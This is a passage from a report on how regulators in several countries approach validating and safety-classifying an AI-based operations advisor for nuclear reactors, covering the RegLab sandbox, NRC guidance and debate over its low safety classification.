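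Existing software and control room standards seem to cover most of what is needed to validate and approve the physics-based version of OAPS. Their gaps matter more for a version with a neural network, because there is no agreed rule for how much data is enough or which tests a network must pass.

### RegLab and newer guidance

Regulators have been using sandboxes to look for such rules, working with industry to examine a realistic but hypothetical system. In RegLab's first cycle, participants wrote a mock case for the safety, security and environmental protection of an anomaly-detection system and discussed it at two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

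Participants did not consider explainability sufficient on its own, but they still wanted AI systems to "show their working" in a form that auditors can check and measure. For OAPS, a stored record of the inputs, predicted limits and rejected plans would meet this need better than a fluent written explanation of, for example, xenon behaviour. NEA reports that the project also called for standards on AI verification and validation and for practical limits on where plants should use AI.

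These findings come from discussions of a hypothetical system, so they show what experienced reviewers would ask for but not whether those requests would catch real errors. Sefta and Smeatham (2025) state in *International Regulatory Sandbox* that a sandbox neither endorses a technology nor shortens the approval process. Later sandbox cycles, planned until 2027, include AI in operational support, which is closer to OAPS.

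France's nuclear regulator and South Korea's atomic energy research institute both support RegLab. France is also working with Germany and the United States on AI that analyzes written event reports, but this work has little bearing on reactor control. An annex to the IAEA's 2025 report covers the China Nuclear Power Engineering Company's framework for intelligent nuclear plants, but the framework does not bind Chinese plants as a regulation would.

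In the United States, a February 2026 NRC report studies a graded approach to advanced condition monitoring, in which the evidence required depends on the risk. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the agency has also proposed a 553-page revision of its reactor licensing rules, which could change the approval route described above. The NRC was still discussing regulatory and technical considerations for AI at a workshop in September.

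Under an executive order of September 29, 2026, the NRC is replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, so readers looking for later US documents will need to search for the new term. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies. A simple network that forecasts xenon could therefore be labeled super intelligence, but the label does not indicate its abilities or the evidence it needs.

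### Whether low classification is justified

Supporters of a low safety classification can point out that operators already use planning software to calculate boron doses, and that OAPS does the same kind of calculation more often. Developing OAPS to the standards required of a shutdown system would cost far more and might leave operators with worse tools.

Critics can reply that classifying a system by who carries out the action does not account for automation bias or the chance of the same software fault at several plants. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC support part of this criticism, noting that fault tolerance and software verification remain important even for systems classified as nonsafety.

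Classification also affects which future standards will apply. *New Work Item Proposal*, published by the British standards body BSI, describes a planned IEC specification on the explainability of AI in nuclear facilities. Its scope excludes instrumentation and control systems important to safety. Its explainability requirements would therefore apply to an unclassified advisor but not to the same advisor in a higher class, where the need for explanation is greater. Other standards may eventually cover those systems.

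A plant's engineers could make the dispute more concrete by assuming that operators follow every recommendation. They would simulate the result of following the worst advice the software can display, such as maximum dilution during a return to full power. If the plant stayed within its accident analyses, the low classification would not depend on anyone noticing the error. If it exceeded them, the owner could add a small, simple program of higher classification to cap the displayed dose and leave the optimizer in the lower class.
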